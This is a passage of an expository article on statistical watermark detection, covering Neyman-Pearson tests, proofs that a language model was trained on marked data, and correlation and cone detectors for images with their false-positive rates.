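# Neyman-Pearson watermark detection and proof that a model was trained on marked data

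## Marked data, secret keys and the errors a detector can make

Data watermarking means making small changes to text, images or sound before release so that the owner can recognise later uses of them. The later use has usually been a copy, such as a photograph on somebody else's website. It can also be training, where a company collects text from the web and uses it to build a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The text may then never reappear word for word.

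Suppose a news publisher adds a random nine-digit number to each article it puts online. It later suspects that a company trained a chatbot on those articles, and it wants to show this to someone who has no reason to take its word, such as a judge. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024), the source of the nine-digit number, calls such a demonstration a training data proof. Many publishers would like to have one. In June 2026 a large group of them sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement (Bryant, 2026, *OpenAI and Microsoft Sued for Mass Copyright Infringement by News Publisher Coalition*). USA Today's parent company and several of its newspapers sued OpenAI in October, accusing it of training ChatGPT on their news content (Law360, *USA Today Adds To Pile Of Newspaper Suits Against OpenAI*).

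In its 2023 lawsuit, the New York Times could point to long passages of old articles that ChatGPT reproduced. Few owners can do the same. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) observe that a large newspaper's articles may have many copies across the internet, while most rightholders' works do not, and that a model cannot recite most of its training text. A mark gives the owner something to look for in those cases. Wei, Wang and Jia also note that training on someone's work is not automatically an infringement, so even a perfect proof would establish only that the training happened.

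### Three questions that look alike

A mark is a change that the owner makes to the data before release. The key is the secret random choice that determines which of many possible marks the owner used. For the publisher, the marks are the numbers in the articles, and the key is the random draw that produced them. "Watermark detection" can refer to any of three different questions that people ask when they have a key.

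A detector tests whether a particular file carries a mark. A photographer who finds a picture online can run a detector on it with the key, and the result applies only to that picture. If the publisher found its articles on the company's servers, the nine-digit numbers would confirm where the files came from, but they wouldn't show whether the company had ever trained a model on them.

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI now watermark text that their models generate, as Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the method. After "The weather today was cold and", a model might continue with "overcast" or "grey", and a random number ordinarily determines which. With watermarking, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice, so someone with the key can check whether a long run of choices fits.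 A positive result means that Claude, Anthropic's model, probably had a part in the text, but does not show whether Claude wrote it or heavily edited it. A negative result does not show that a person wrote the text.

The publisher wants to know whether a developer trained a model on marked data, so the test is now of the model rather than a file or a passage. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) distinguish their test, which takes a model as its input, from an ordinary watermark detector, which takes a text. The suspect model is the model under test, and an innocent model is one whose developer did not train it on the marked data.

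The last two questions are easy to confuse because the same mark can help answer both. Sander and colleagues trained a model on text from another, watermarked model and found faint traces of the watermark in the new model. They call this property of the data radioactivity, a term coined in earlier work on images. They also found that running the ordinary text detector on the new model's output was a poor way to detect these traces, so a detector that works well on passages may be nearly useless for testing whether a model was trained on marked text.

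### A test with twenty coin tosses

The same kind of statistical test works for each of these questions, and an example with coins shows its parts. Anna tosses a fair coin twenty times and writes the results in a notebook, which she keeps secret. Later, Ben hands in a list of twenty heads and tails. Anna suspects that he copied it from her notebook, so she counts the places where the two lists agree.

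Her notebook is the key and the number of agreements is the score. The null hypothesis, the claim that the test tries to reject, is that Ben never had access to the notebook. The alternative hypothesis is that he copied from it, perhaps with mistakes. If the null hypothesis is true, each place agrees with probability one half, whatever Ben wrote down, because his list has no connection with Anna's tosses. The probability of exactly $k$ agreements is then

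$$\Pr(k) = \binom{20}{k}\,\frac{1}{2^{20}},$$

and these probabilities together make up the null distribution, which describes how the score behaves when there is nothing to find. Ten agreements is the most likely result.

Anna now picks a threshold and accuses Ben if the score reaches it. The false-positive rate, called the false-alarm probability in older papers, is the probability that she accuses him when the null hypothesis is true. Power is the probability that she accuses him when the accusation is true, and it depends on how well he copied.

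| Accuse from | False-positive rate | Power, if Ben gets 90% of places right | Power, if he gets 75% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 agreements | 5.8% | 99.8% | 79% |
| 15 agreements | 2.1% | 98.9% | 62% |
| 16 agreements | 0.59% | 95.7% | 41% |
| 17 agreements | 0.13% | 86.7% | 23% |

To keep her false-positive rate at or below 1%, Anna must see at least sixteen agreements before she accuses anyone. Her test is then calibrated, which means that its real false-positive rate, 0.59%, does not exceed the stated 1%. But she will miss a careless copier more often than she catches one. More data would help. With a hundred tosses, she could accuse at 63 or more agreements, keep the false-positive rate at about 0.6%, and catch the same careless copier more than 99% of the time.

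A p-value is the same calculation applied to a single result. It is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a score at least as extreme as the one observed. Seventeen agreements give a p-value of 0.0013, and twelve give 0.25. Accusing whenever the p-value is 0.01 or less is the same rule as accusing at sixteen or more agreements.

The p-value of 0.0013 was calculated by assuming that Ben is innocent, so it is not the probability that he is innocent, though people often read it that way. To get that probability, Anna would also have to know how common copying is. Suppose 1,000 people hand in lists and one of them copied, with 90% accuracy. With the threshold at sixteen, she should expect to accuse about six innocent people along with the copier, so most of her accusations would be false even though each has a p-value below 0.01. If 500 of the 1,000 had copied, the same rule would accuse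 about three innocent people and 478 copiers.

Specialists make this mistake too. Sander and colleagues correctly explain a p-value of one in a million as the chance of so extreme a result if the developer had not trained on the marked text. In the next sentence, they add that a value near 0.5 makes the result equally likely under both hypotheses. That does not follow, because a p-value is calculated without using the alternative hypothesis. A p-value of 0.5 means that half of all cases without training on the marked text would score at least as high.

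Dao and colleagues put watermark detection in this form, testing the null hypothesis that the content and the key are independent against the alternative that they are not. For the publisher, the null hypothesis would be that the company built its chatbot without the marked articles. Anna could work out her null distribution because she knew how her coin behaved, but nobody can retrain a large chatbot without the disputed articles to see how it would behave.

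### What a tester can see of a language model

The publisher also needs a score, which it has to compute from something it can measure about the model. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, the software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats. In training, the developer runs existing text through the model and adjusts its internal numbers to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next.

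The usual measure of how well a model predicts a text $x$ of $n$ tokens is its loss, the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

Suppose each digit in one of the publisher's nine-digit numbers is one token. A model with no information about the number can do little better than give each digit a probability of one tenth, for a loss of about 2.3 per digit. A model that has memorised the number might give each correct digit a probability of 0.9, for a loss of about 0.1. Low loss on a string that nobody could guess is the simplest trace a mark can leave. Researchers call a string inserted for this purpose a canary.

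Wei and colleagues say that memorisation is more likely when the training data contains more copies of a text and when the model is larger. A large model that passes once over its data will not normally memorise a document that occurs only a few times. This is a reason not to give every article its own number, and their design instead repeats one random string across a whole collection. When they trained models on such collections, the loss on the string fell quickly as they added it to more documents and then levelled off, with little gain in detection beyond about 200 documents.

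The stage at which the marked data entered training also matters. Developers first pretrain a model on a huge, loosely sorted body of text, much of it from the web, and then fine-tune it on a smaller set chosen to teach it particular tasks or behaviour. One publisher's articles are a tiny share of the pretraining data but could be a noticeable share of the fine-tuning data. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, still detected their mark when marked text made up less than 5% of the fine-tuning tokens. This is encouraging for the owner of a benchmark or a specialised dataset, but it is weak evidence about pretraining, where Wei and colleagues found that a mark becomes harder to detect as the training data grow, unless the model grows as well.

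What the publisher can measure depends on its access to the model. With text-only access, it can send prompts and read the replies. With probability access, it can also see token probabilities, loss or next-token predictions on texts it chooses. Anyone who can download a model has probability access. The public has text-only access to most commercial chatbots, although *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) notes that some commercial services return probabilities.

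This distinction is hard to follow in the literature because "black-box" can mean either level of access. Wei and colleagues say their detection needs only black-box access, but their score is the model's loss. Zhang and colleagues also apply the term to attacks that rely on loss. Huang and colleagues use "black-box" for a tester who sees only generated text, and call access to probabilities "grey-box". *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) also limits "black-box" to generated text. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026), which studies how to tell what kind of data a model was fine-tuned on, still uses the term both ways. Its "black-box" method needs token probabilities, and it describes a separate check as text-only black-box access.

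Whether a tester can see a model's probabilities or only its text can determine whether a test finds anything. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a mid-sized open model, on marked questions from the exam benchmark MMLU, using a mark of the kind that Sander and colleagues had studied. The median p-value over five runs was about $8 \times 10^{-9}$ with probability access and 0.36, which is no evidence, with text-only access. But a mark that Huang and colleagues designed for text-only access, based on pairs of words that occur together unusually often, reached about $1.3 \times 10^{-4}$ on the same base model and benchmark. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) takes another approach, planting a made-up fact and later asking the model about it. When a method is said to need only black-box access, it is therefore worth checking whether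 its score requires probabilities or only text.

### Why the false accusation comes first

An owner whose test has little power will be tempted to lower the threshold. Lowering Anna's from sixteen agreements to fourteen nearly doubles her chance of catching the careless copier but makes a false accusation about ten times as likely. Under the approach that the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson set out in 1933, the tester can't trade a higher false-positive rate for more power, because she fixes that rate first and only then seeks as much power as possible. Their lemma identifies the most powerful test at that rate when both hypotheses are fully specified.

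A missed detection leaves the publisher roughly where it was before, still able to look for other evidence, but a false detection makes a developer answer for something it did not do. Dao and colleagues point to lawsuits over alleged AI cheating in schools, where a false positive means wrongly accusing a student. They consider detectors that judge by style, such as GPTZero, insufficient for such serious decisions, however accurate on average, because these detectors have no guarantee on the false-positive rate.

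A judge also needs to know the false-positive rate to interpret a positive result. A test that flags every model has perfect power but is worthless as evidence, so Zhang and colleagues require the owner to show that a false accusation would be very unlikely. The owner can seldom promise much about power because it depends on things the owner doesn't know: how many of the articles the company collected, how often they recur in the training data and how the company trained on them.

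Editing watermarked text can make the watermark much harder to detect without raising the detector's false-positive rate. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1%, but only 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words. Even without edits, a 1% false-positive rate is high for a detector in wide use, because it would mean falsely flagging about 10,000 of every million passages that people wrote themselves.

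## How image and audio watermark detectors set a threshold

Anna counted agreements, but she could have scored Ben's list in other ways, for example by looking only for long matching runs. The Neyman-Pearson lemma identifies the best score. Suppose that a tester observes data $y$, and that the null and alternative hypotheses each assign a probability density to every possible $y$, written $p_0(y)$ and $p_1(y)$. The tester allows a false-positive rate of at most $\alpha$. No test within that limit has more power than the one that accuses when

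$$\frac{p_1(y)}{p_0(y)} > \eta,$$

with $\eta$ chosen to make the false-positive rate exactly $\alpha$. The left-hand side is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable the data are under the alternative than under the null.

The reasoning is like shopping on a fixed budget. Any test comes down to a set of observations that trigger an accusation. Adding an observation $y$ to the set uses up $p_0(y)$ of the permitted false-positive rate and contributes $p_1(y)$ to the power, so the tester should take the observations with the highest ratio first and stop when the budget runs out. Call the resulting set $A$, and let $B$ be the set for any other test within the budget. Because $A$ uses the whole budget, the observations that are only in $A$ cost at least as much as those that are only in $B$. They also have ratios above $\eta$, while those only in $B$ have ratios of at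 most $\eta$. If $P_0$ and $P_1$ are probabilities under the two hypotheses, then

$$P_1(A\setminus B)\;\ge\;\eta\,P_0(A\setminus B)\;\ge\;\eta\,P_0(B\setminus A)\;\ge\;P_1(B\setminus A),$$

so switching from $A$ to $B$ can't increase the power.

By the lemma, Anna was right to count agreements. If Ben copies with 90% accuracy, each additional agreement multiplies the likelihood ratio by nine, so ranking lists by the ratio gives the same order as ranking them by number of agreements. The order is the same for any accuracy above one half, so she doesn't need to know how carefully he copied.

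### The correlation detector

Detectors for images and audio usually work on transform coefficients, numbers that describe how strongly patterns of different sizes or frequencies occur in a file. Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the coefficients of the host, the content before marking. The key determines a pattern $u_1,\dots,u_n$ in which every entry is $+1$ or $-1$, and the owner adds this pattern at a small strength $\gamma$. Engineers call this a spread-spectrum mark because it spreads a weak signal over many coefficients. Given coefficients $y_i$, the hypotheses are

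$$H_0: y_i = x_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad H_1: y_i = x_i + \gamma u_i .$$

The detector has no access to the original, so the host acts as noise that hides the mark. Suppose that the host coefficients are independent and normal, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then

$$\ln\frac{p_1(y)}{p_0(y)}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{y_i^2-(y_i-\gamma u_i)^2}{2\sigma^2}=\frac{\gamma}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_iy_i-\frac{n\gamma^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

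because every $u_i^2$ equals 1. Only the sum $\sum u_iy_i$ depends on the data. The most powerful test therefore computes the mean correlation

$$C=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_iy_i$$

and reports a mark when $C$ exceeds some threshold $\tau$. Merhav and Sabbag (2007), in *Optimal Watermark Embedding and Detection Strategies Under Limited Detection Resources*, describe this as elementary detection theory once the embedding is additive and the host Gaussian, meaning normally distributed.

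Under the null hypothesis, $C$ is an average of $n$ independent normal variables, so it is itself normal, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt n$. Let $z_\alpha$ be the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$. Then

$$\tau=z_\alpha\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n},\qquad \text{power}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma\sqrt n}{\sigma}-z_\alpha\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The power formula follows because the mark shifts the mean of $C$ to $\gamma$ and leaves its spread alone.

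Suppose a mark adds plus or minus 1 to each of 10,000 coefficients whose standard deviation is 10. The mark is a tenth of the host's typical size, too small to detect in a single coefficient. Kwitt, Meerwald and Uhl used the same ratio in *Efficient Detection of Additive Watermarking in the DWT-Domain* and saw no visible damage. Under the null hypothesis, the mean correlation over all 10,000 coefficients has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the mark raises that average to 1. For a false-positive rate of one in a million, $z_\alpha$ is 4.75, so the threshold is 4.75 × 0.1 = 0.475.

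| False-positive rate | Threshold | Power at full strength | Power if processing halves the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 0.309 | nearly 100% | 97% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.475 | nearly 100% | 60% |
| $10^{-9}$ | 0.600 | 99.997% | 16% |
| $10^{-12}$ | 0.703 | 99.8% | 2% |

Setting a very small false-positive rate causes few extra missed detections when the mark is intact, but many more when compression or editing has weakened it. The owner can compensate by marking more coefficients. With four times as many, a half-strength mark is as easy to detect as the full-strength mark was before.

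The strength $\gamma$ does not appear in the formula for the threshold, so for a Gaussian host the same test is the most powerful for every positive strength, much as Anna's was for every level of accuracy. *A constructive and unifying framework for zero-bit watermarking* (Furon, 2006) points out more generally that, for any given score, the threshold depends only on what happens under the null hypothesis. An engineer can therefore set the threshold without knowing how the owner will embed the mark or what an attacker will do to it.

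### Hosts with heavy tails

Most coefficients in a real image are close to zero and a few, at edges and textures, are very large, so their distribution is usually not Gaussian. The correlation detector multiplies each coefficient by the matching entry in the watermark pattern, so the few large ones contribute most of the noise.

The lemma still applies, but the likelihood ratio now needs a better model of the host. A common choice is the generalised Gaussian density, proportional to $\exp(-|x/a|^{\beta})$, where $a$ sets the scale and $\beta$ the shape. The ordinary Gaussian has $\beta=2$, and smaller values give heavier tails. An alternative is the Cauchy density, proportional to $1/(s^2+x^2)$ with scale $s$, which has even heavier tails. The log-likelihood ratios are

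$$\sum_{i}\frac{|y_i|^{\beta}-|y_i-\gamma u_i|^{\beta}}{a^{\beta}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_i\ln\frac{s^2+y_i^2}{s^2+(y_i-\gamma u_i)^2}.$$

With $\beta=1$, no coefficient can add or subtract more than $\gamma/a$. In the Cauchy score, a coefficient's contribution approaches zero as the coefficient becomes very large.

Hernández, Amado and Pérez-González, in *Novel Techniques for Watermark Extraction in the DCT Domain*, marked the test photograph Lena with 1,000 different keys. The image stayed fixed, so the probabilities are over the random choice of key. The squared mean of the detector's score, divided by the score's variance, was 21.4 decibels for the correlation detector and 29.4 for the generalised Gaussian detector with $\beta=1/2$. The gain of eight decibels is a factor of about 6.3, roughly what the owner would gain by marking six times as many coefficients. With ratios this high,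 both detectors would find an intact mark almost every time, so the benefit is a larger margin against later damage.

The threshold is harder to justify than before. These scores are sums of many terms, and engineers usually cite the central limit theorem to treat the sum as normal, then use a normal quantile again. Furon, Jégourel and colleagues (2009) call this use of the theorem "abusive" in *Estimating the Probability of False Alarm for a Zero-Bit Watermarking Technique*. The normal approximation is good in the middle of the distribution but can be very poor in the extreme tail, which determines a false-positive rate of one in a million. The Berry-Esseen bound, the usual guarantee on the approximation's error, shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$. With 10,000 terms, it allows an error of about 0.005 at best, thousands of times the probability the engineer wants to control.

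### When the strength is unknown or the mark is not additive

Both heavy-tailed scores depend on the mark's strength $\gamma$, which the detector usually doesn't know. An embedder can hide a stronger mark in a textured photograph than in a clear sky, and later processing weakens the mark. Furon therefore assumes only that $\gamma$ is small and positive when a mark is present. He studies zero-bit watermarking, in which the mark carries no message and the detector decides only whether it is present. The null hypothesis is $\gamma = 0$, and the alternative is $\gamma > 0$.

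One test may no longer be the most powerful for all of those values. Furon uses the locally most powerful test, whose power rises fastest as the strength increases from zero. Its score is the derivative of the log-likelihood at zero strength. For an additive mark in independent noise with density $p$, this is

$$-\sum_i u_i\,\frac{p'(y_i)}{p(y_i)} .$$

For Gaussian noise the score is again the correlation, up to a constant. For $\beta=1$ the score correlates the pattern with only the signs of the coefficients. For Cauchy noise each term of the score is $2u_iy_i/(s^2+y_i^2)$.

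Furon then reverses the problem and asks how to embed the mark when the detector is fixed. The embedder should change the host in the direction that raises the detector's score fastest. Combining the two conditions gives a differential equation, and many well-known schemes are solutions of it. The equation assumes a limit in which the number of coefficients grows and the mark's power per coefficient goes to zero, so it can guide design but does not supply a threshold for a given image.

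Another way to handle an unknown strength is to estimate it from the file and insert the estimate into the likelihood ratio. This is the generalised likelihood-ratio test, and the estimation is difficult when the noise is not Gaussian. Kwitt and colleagues prefer the Rao test, which has the same performance in large samples but needs estimates only under the null hypothesis. For a Cauchy host, its score is

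$$\frac{8\hat s^2}{n}\left[\sum_i\frac{u_iy_i}{\hat s^2+y_i^2}\right]^2,$$

where $\hat s$ is the estimated scale. Apart from the scaling factor, this is the square of the locally most powerful score. Under the null hypothesis it approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so the threshold for a rate of $10^{-6}$ is about 23.9 for every image.

Kwitt and colleagues checked the assumed distributions on six images with 1,000 random marks each. A check of that size can reveal a badly wrong distribution, but it gives almost no evidence about events that should occur once in a million trials. They also found that the best-fitting host model does not always give the best detector. For the generalised Gaussian version of the Rao test, the maximum-likelihood estimate of $\beta$ was often far from the value that gave the most power. They suspect this is why an earlier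 detector of the same kind sometimes did worse than plain correlation.

Some schemes multiply each coefficient instead of adding to it, so that $y_i=x_i(1+\gamma u_i)$. Plain correlation is then nearly useless, because a host coefficient with mean zero still has mean zero after scaling, whichever sign $u_i$ has. Scaling does change the variance. As Merhav and Sabbag explain, the likelihood-ratio test for a Gaussian host compares the variance of the coefficients where $u_i=+1$ with that of the coefficients where $u_i=-1$.

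Ng's *Statistical Models for Digital Watermarking* extends the likelihood-ratio test for multiplicative marks to any host density. The null hypothesis includes both unmarked files and files that carry somebody else's mark, which is sensible because the owner wants to recognise one particular mark. For weak marks, Ng shows that the likelihood under this mixed null is close to the likelihood for an unmarked file. The threshold again comes from a normal approximation, so the objection about the tail still applies.

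### A cone around the key

Even the simple correlation detector needs an accurate value for the host's standard deviation. If the engineer in the worked example assumes 10 but the true value is 11, the threshold of 0.475 gives a false-positive rate of about $7.8\times10^{-6}$, nearly eight times the stated rate.

The normalised correlation avoids this problem by dividing by the lengths of the two vectors:

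$$T=\frac{\sum_i u_iy_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}=\cos\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the received coefficients and the key's pattern. Doubling every coefficient leaves $T$ unchanged. The rule "report a mark if $T>t$" accepts every vector within a fixed angle of $u$, and these vectors form a cone with its tip at the origin and its axis along $u$. A rule that uses $|T|$ accepts a second cone in the opposite direction as well.

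The false-positive rate follows from geometry. If the unmarked coefficients are independent and normal with mean zero and equal variance, their joint density depends only on the length of the vector, so no direction is more likely than another. This property is called isotropy. The direction of $y$ is then a random point on the unit sphere in $n$ dimensions, and the false-positive rate is the share of the sphere's surface inside the cone. Points at angle $\varphi$ from the axis form a smaller sphere of radius $\sin\varphi$, whose size is proportional to $\sin^{n-2}\varphi$. For a single cone with $t\ge 0$,

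$$P_{\text{one cone}}=\frac{\int_0^{\arccos t}\sin^{n-2}\varphi\,d\varphi}{\int_0^{\pi}\sin^{n-2}\varphi\,d\varphi}=\frac12\,I_{1-t^2}\!\left(\frac{n-1}{2},\frac12\right).$$

The second form comes from the substitution $s=\sin^2\varphi$. Here $I$ is the regularised incomplete beta function, which standard statistical software can compute. Two opposite cones have twice the area, so

$$P_{\text{two cones}}=1-I_{t^2}\!\left(\frac12,\frac{n-1}{2}\right).$$

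In three dimensions the one-cone formula reduces to $(1-t)/2$, so a threshold of 0.95 accepts 2.5% of random directions. In twenty dimensions the same threshold accepts about 2.4 in 100 billion. With the 10,000 coefficients of the worked example, a threshold of only 0.0475, or an angle of 87.3 degrees, accepts one in a million random directions. This cone is almost as wide as a half-space but contains only a millionth of all directions, because nearly every direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to the key.

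According to Furon and colleagues, Miller and Bloom had calculated the rate by numerically evaluating the solid angle of the cone, and others had used approximations for large $n$. Furon and colleagues derived the closed-form formula from the F-distribution and thought it strange that nobody had found it before. They write the score without an absolute value, but their formula and numerical result count both cones, so a detector with a single cone has half the rate they give.

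The formula does not include the host's variance or the mark's strength, but it does require isotropy, and real images are not isotropic by themselves. Designers must therefore either construct features so that unmarked content has no preferred direction or rely on a randomly drawn key, which changes what the false-positive rate means. Later researchers applied the same formula to neural network weights.

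### The sense in which the cone is optimal

Merhav and Sabbag proved that the double cone is optimal among detectors that use only the energy $\sum y_i^2$ and the correlation $\sum u_iy_i$. They assumed that the host is Gaussian with an unknown variance, and required the false-positive rate to be at most $e^{-\lambda n}$ whatever that variance is. The double cone is optimal in the sense that, as $n$ grows, its probability of missing the mark falls at the fastest exponential rate possible for such a detector.

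The central argument is short. Group together all vectors with the same energy and the same correlation, up to a small tolerance. The detector cannot distinguish the members of a group, so it must accept all of them or none. If a group's total probability under the null hypothesis exceeds $e^{-\lambda n}$, accepting it would break the limit, and no permitted detector can include it. The best detector accepts all the other groups. There are few enough of them that their combined probability still falls at essentially the required exponential rate. For a Gaussian host this leads to the rule

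$$|T|>\sqrt{1-e^{-2\lambda}} .$$

The result does not rule out a better detector that uses more information about the image, and it does not give a usable threshold for a finite number of coefficients. For large $n$, the false-positive rate behaves like $(1-t^2)^{n/2}$ on the exponential scale. With the 10,000 coefficients and the threshold of 0.0475, this expression gives about $1.2\times10^{-5}$, six times the exact rate for two cones. A calibrated test needs the exact rate, which the beta function gives.

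The second cone lets the embedder choose the mark's sign, though it doubles the false-positive rate at a given threshold. Before marking, every host has a small correlation with the pattern by chance. For a weak mark, Merhav and Sabbag's best embedder amounts to adding $+\gamma u$ if this correlation is positive and $-\gamma u$ if it is negative. In the worked example, using $|C|$ raises the threshold from 0.475 to 0.489, but the host's correlation now always adds to the mark's, so the score is at least 0.5 even at half strength. If processing only weakens the mark and adds no noise, power rises from 60% to 100%.

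Noise reduces this advantage but doesn't change the false-positive rate. *Asymptotically Optimum Universal One–Bit Watermarking for Gaussian Covertexts and Gaussian Attacks* (Comesaña, Merhav and Barni, 2008) considers an attacker who adds Gaussian noise. An unmarked Gaussian host is still Gaussian after the noise is added, and only its variance changes, which does not affect the cone detector. The cones therefore remain optimal in Merhav and Sabbag's sense, and the paper also derives the best embedder for this case.

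### How small the rate should be

The right false-positive rate depends on how often the detector will run and on the consequences of a mistake. *Copy Protection for DVD Video* (Bloom, Cox and colleagues, 1999) describes a plan to put a detector in every compliant DVD player and recorder. If a player found a "copy never" mark on an unscrambled recordable disc, it would not play the disc. A false positive could stop a family from watching its own home video. If ten million machines each checked one new home recording a day, a false-positive rate of one in a million would block about ten recordings a day. Keeping the expected number below one a year would require a rate below 1 in 3.65 billion.

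Many image researchers use a false-positive rate of $10^{-6}$. Furon and colleagues give it as the usual upper limit for applications such as long-term digital preservation. BOWS-2, an international contest to break an image watermark, helped to establish the convention. The contest's scheme, which Furon and Bas described in *Broken Arrows* (2008), is a practical version of Merhav and Sabbag's detector. The paper's abstract reports a false-positive rate below $3\times10^{-6}$, slightly looser than the $10^{-6}$ that later work attributes to the contest.

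*Broken Arrows* uses several double cones, and the embedder moves the image into the nearest one. Each extra cone increases the chance that the detector accepts an unmarked image. If one double cone has a false-positive rate of $P$, then $N$ of them together have a rate of at most $NP$. With 50 double cones in 128 dimensions, setting $NP$ to $10^{-6}$ means each cone must have a rate of $2\times10^{-8}$, which raises the threshold on $|T|$ from about 0.415 to 0.469. The total rate equals $NP$ only if the cones do not overlap. Furon and colleagues could calculate the average rate over all keys, but they found no way other than simulation to get the rate for a particular key.

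### Checking a rate too small to observe

Measuring a detector's false-positive rate by testing it on unmarked images takes a great many images. If a detector makes no mistakes on 2,000 unmarked images, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that its false-positive rate is below about 0.15%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million images with no mistakes, and estimating a rate of that size to within 10% would take about 100 million. Furon and colleagues complain that this makes fair comparison almost impossible. A designer whose scheme does badly in a robustness test can always say that it has a lower false-positive rate than its competitors, and nobody can check the claim.

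They therefore split the rare event into a series of less rare ones. The simulation starts with several thousand random vectors drawn from a model of unmarked content. It keeps the half with the highest scores and uses the lowest score among them as an intermediate threshold. It then replaces the discarded vectors with slightly altered copies of the survivors, rejecting any alteration that falls below the intermediate threshold. For Gaussian vectors, a suitable alteration is

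$$x' = \frac{x+\mu g}{\sqrt{1+\mu^2}},$$

where $g$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\mu$ sets the size of the change. Dividing by the square root keeps the distribution the same. Each round halves the probability of the event under study, and the process repeats until the intermediate threshold passes the real one. If this takes $N$ rounds, and a fraction $q$ of the final vectors exceeds the real threshold, the estimated false-positive rate is $q/2^{N-1}$.

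If $\mu$, which sets the size of the change, is too large, nearly every altered vector falls below the intermediate threshold and the simulation stalls. If it is too small, the copies hardly differ from their originals, so the simulation explores very little. Furon and colleagues start with a large value and reduce it whenever more than 70% of changes are rejected.

The method was tested on a case where the cone formula gives the exact answer. With twenty dimensions and a threshold of 0.95 on $|T|$, the false-positive rate is $4.7\times10^{-11}$. Keeping three quarters of the vectors in each round, instead of half, gave more accurate results. In 1,000 repetitions with 12,800 vectors, every estimate was between $4.0\times10^{-11}$ and $5.7\times10^{-11}$. Each repetition ran the detector about a million times, whereas ordinary random sampling would have needed more than two trillion runs for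 the same precision. The estimates are slightly too high on average, which is safer than underestimating the false-positive rate.

The method still depends on a model, because the vectors are drawn from an assumed distribution and not from photographs. Furon and colleagues state that the estimate is accurate only if the model matches the real features. A simulation can therefore confirm that the tail was calculated correctly even when the model of unmarked images is wrong.

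### The cone detector in 2026

*Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) compares the 2008 scheme with two neural-network watermarks, Videoseal and TrustMark. Neural watermarks normally carry a message of a hundred bits or more. The decoder network produces one number per bit, and its sign determines whether the bit is 0 or 1. Gesny and Giboulot treated the numbers themselves as a vector and measured its angle to a secret pattern of plus and minus ones. This turned both systems into cone detectors, so they could use the same formula to set the false-positive rate at $10^{-6}$ for all three.

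Gesny and Giboulot chose this rate deliberately. Developers of recent systems compete to embed longer messages, which allow extremely small false-positive rates when nobody has tampered with the image. Gesny and Giboulot argue that a guaranteed rate of $10^{-100}$ under a few kinds of processing is worth far less than one of $10^{-6}$ under every possible attack.

The experiments used 200 photographs, all marked with the same amount of distortion, about two brightness levels on a scale from 0 to 255. An attacker with full knowledge of the neural detectors could erase their marks by changing the image by roughly a quarter of a brightness level. Erasing the *Broken Arrows* mark from every image took about ten times as much distortion, even though Gesny and Giboulot gave the attacker its secret key. *Broken Arrows* was also much more robust against an attacker who could only submit images to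 the detector and see its yes-or-no answers. Videoseal was slightly more robust against compression and other attacks that don't use the detector. The comparison left out cropping and rotation, which modern systems typically handle, so it does not show that *Broken Arrows*, the older scheme, is better overall.

These experiments measured how well the marks survive. The false-positive rate of $10^{-6}$ came from the cone formula, and 200 photographs are far too few to test it. A neural decoder's outputs are not isotropic (equally likely to point in any direction) by default, so Gesny and Giboulot first whitened them, which removes correlations between the outputs and equalises their variances. Whitening does not by itself make the outputs isotropic, and at one in a million a small remaining departure from isotropy could change the rate considerably.

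## Two meanings of the false-positive rate

The cone formula gives the probability that a random direction lies within a certain angle of a fixed one, whether the random direction belongs to the unmarked image or to the key. But the two cases give different guarantees to anyone facing an accusation.

In copy control, the key is fixed. Every machine in the proposed DVD plan would have looked for the same mark. A manufacturer needs to know how often a detector will mistakenly find that mark in unmarked recordings.

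In leak tracing, by contrast, the file is fixed and the key is random. A film studio marks each recipient's copy with a different, randomly drawn key and later checks a leaked file against all the keys. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025) mentions marks that can identify the cinema where somebody recorded a film, and even the seat and the time. For an innocent recipient, the relevant false-positive rate is the probability that a randomly drawn key would match the leaked file.

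A standard textbook, *Digital Watermarking and Steganography* by Cox, Miller and colleagues (2008), treats the two cases separately, as "random-work" and "random-watermark" false positives, where a work is any piece of content. Let $D(x,u)=1$ if the detector with key $u$ reports a mark in content $x$, and let capital letters stand for random quantities. The two rates are

$$R_{\text{content}}(u)=\Pr_X[D(X,u)=1]\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{key}}(x)=\Pr_U[D(x,U)=1].$$

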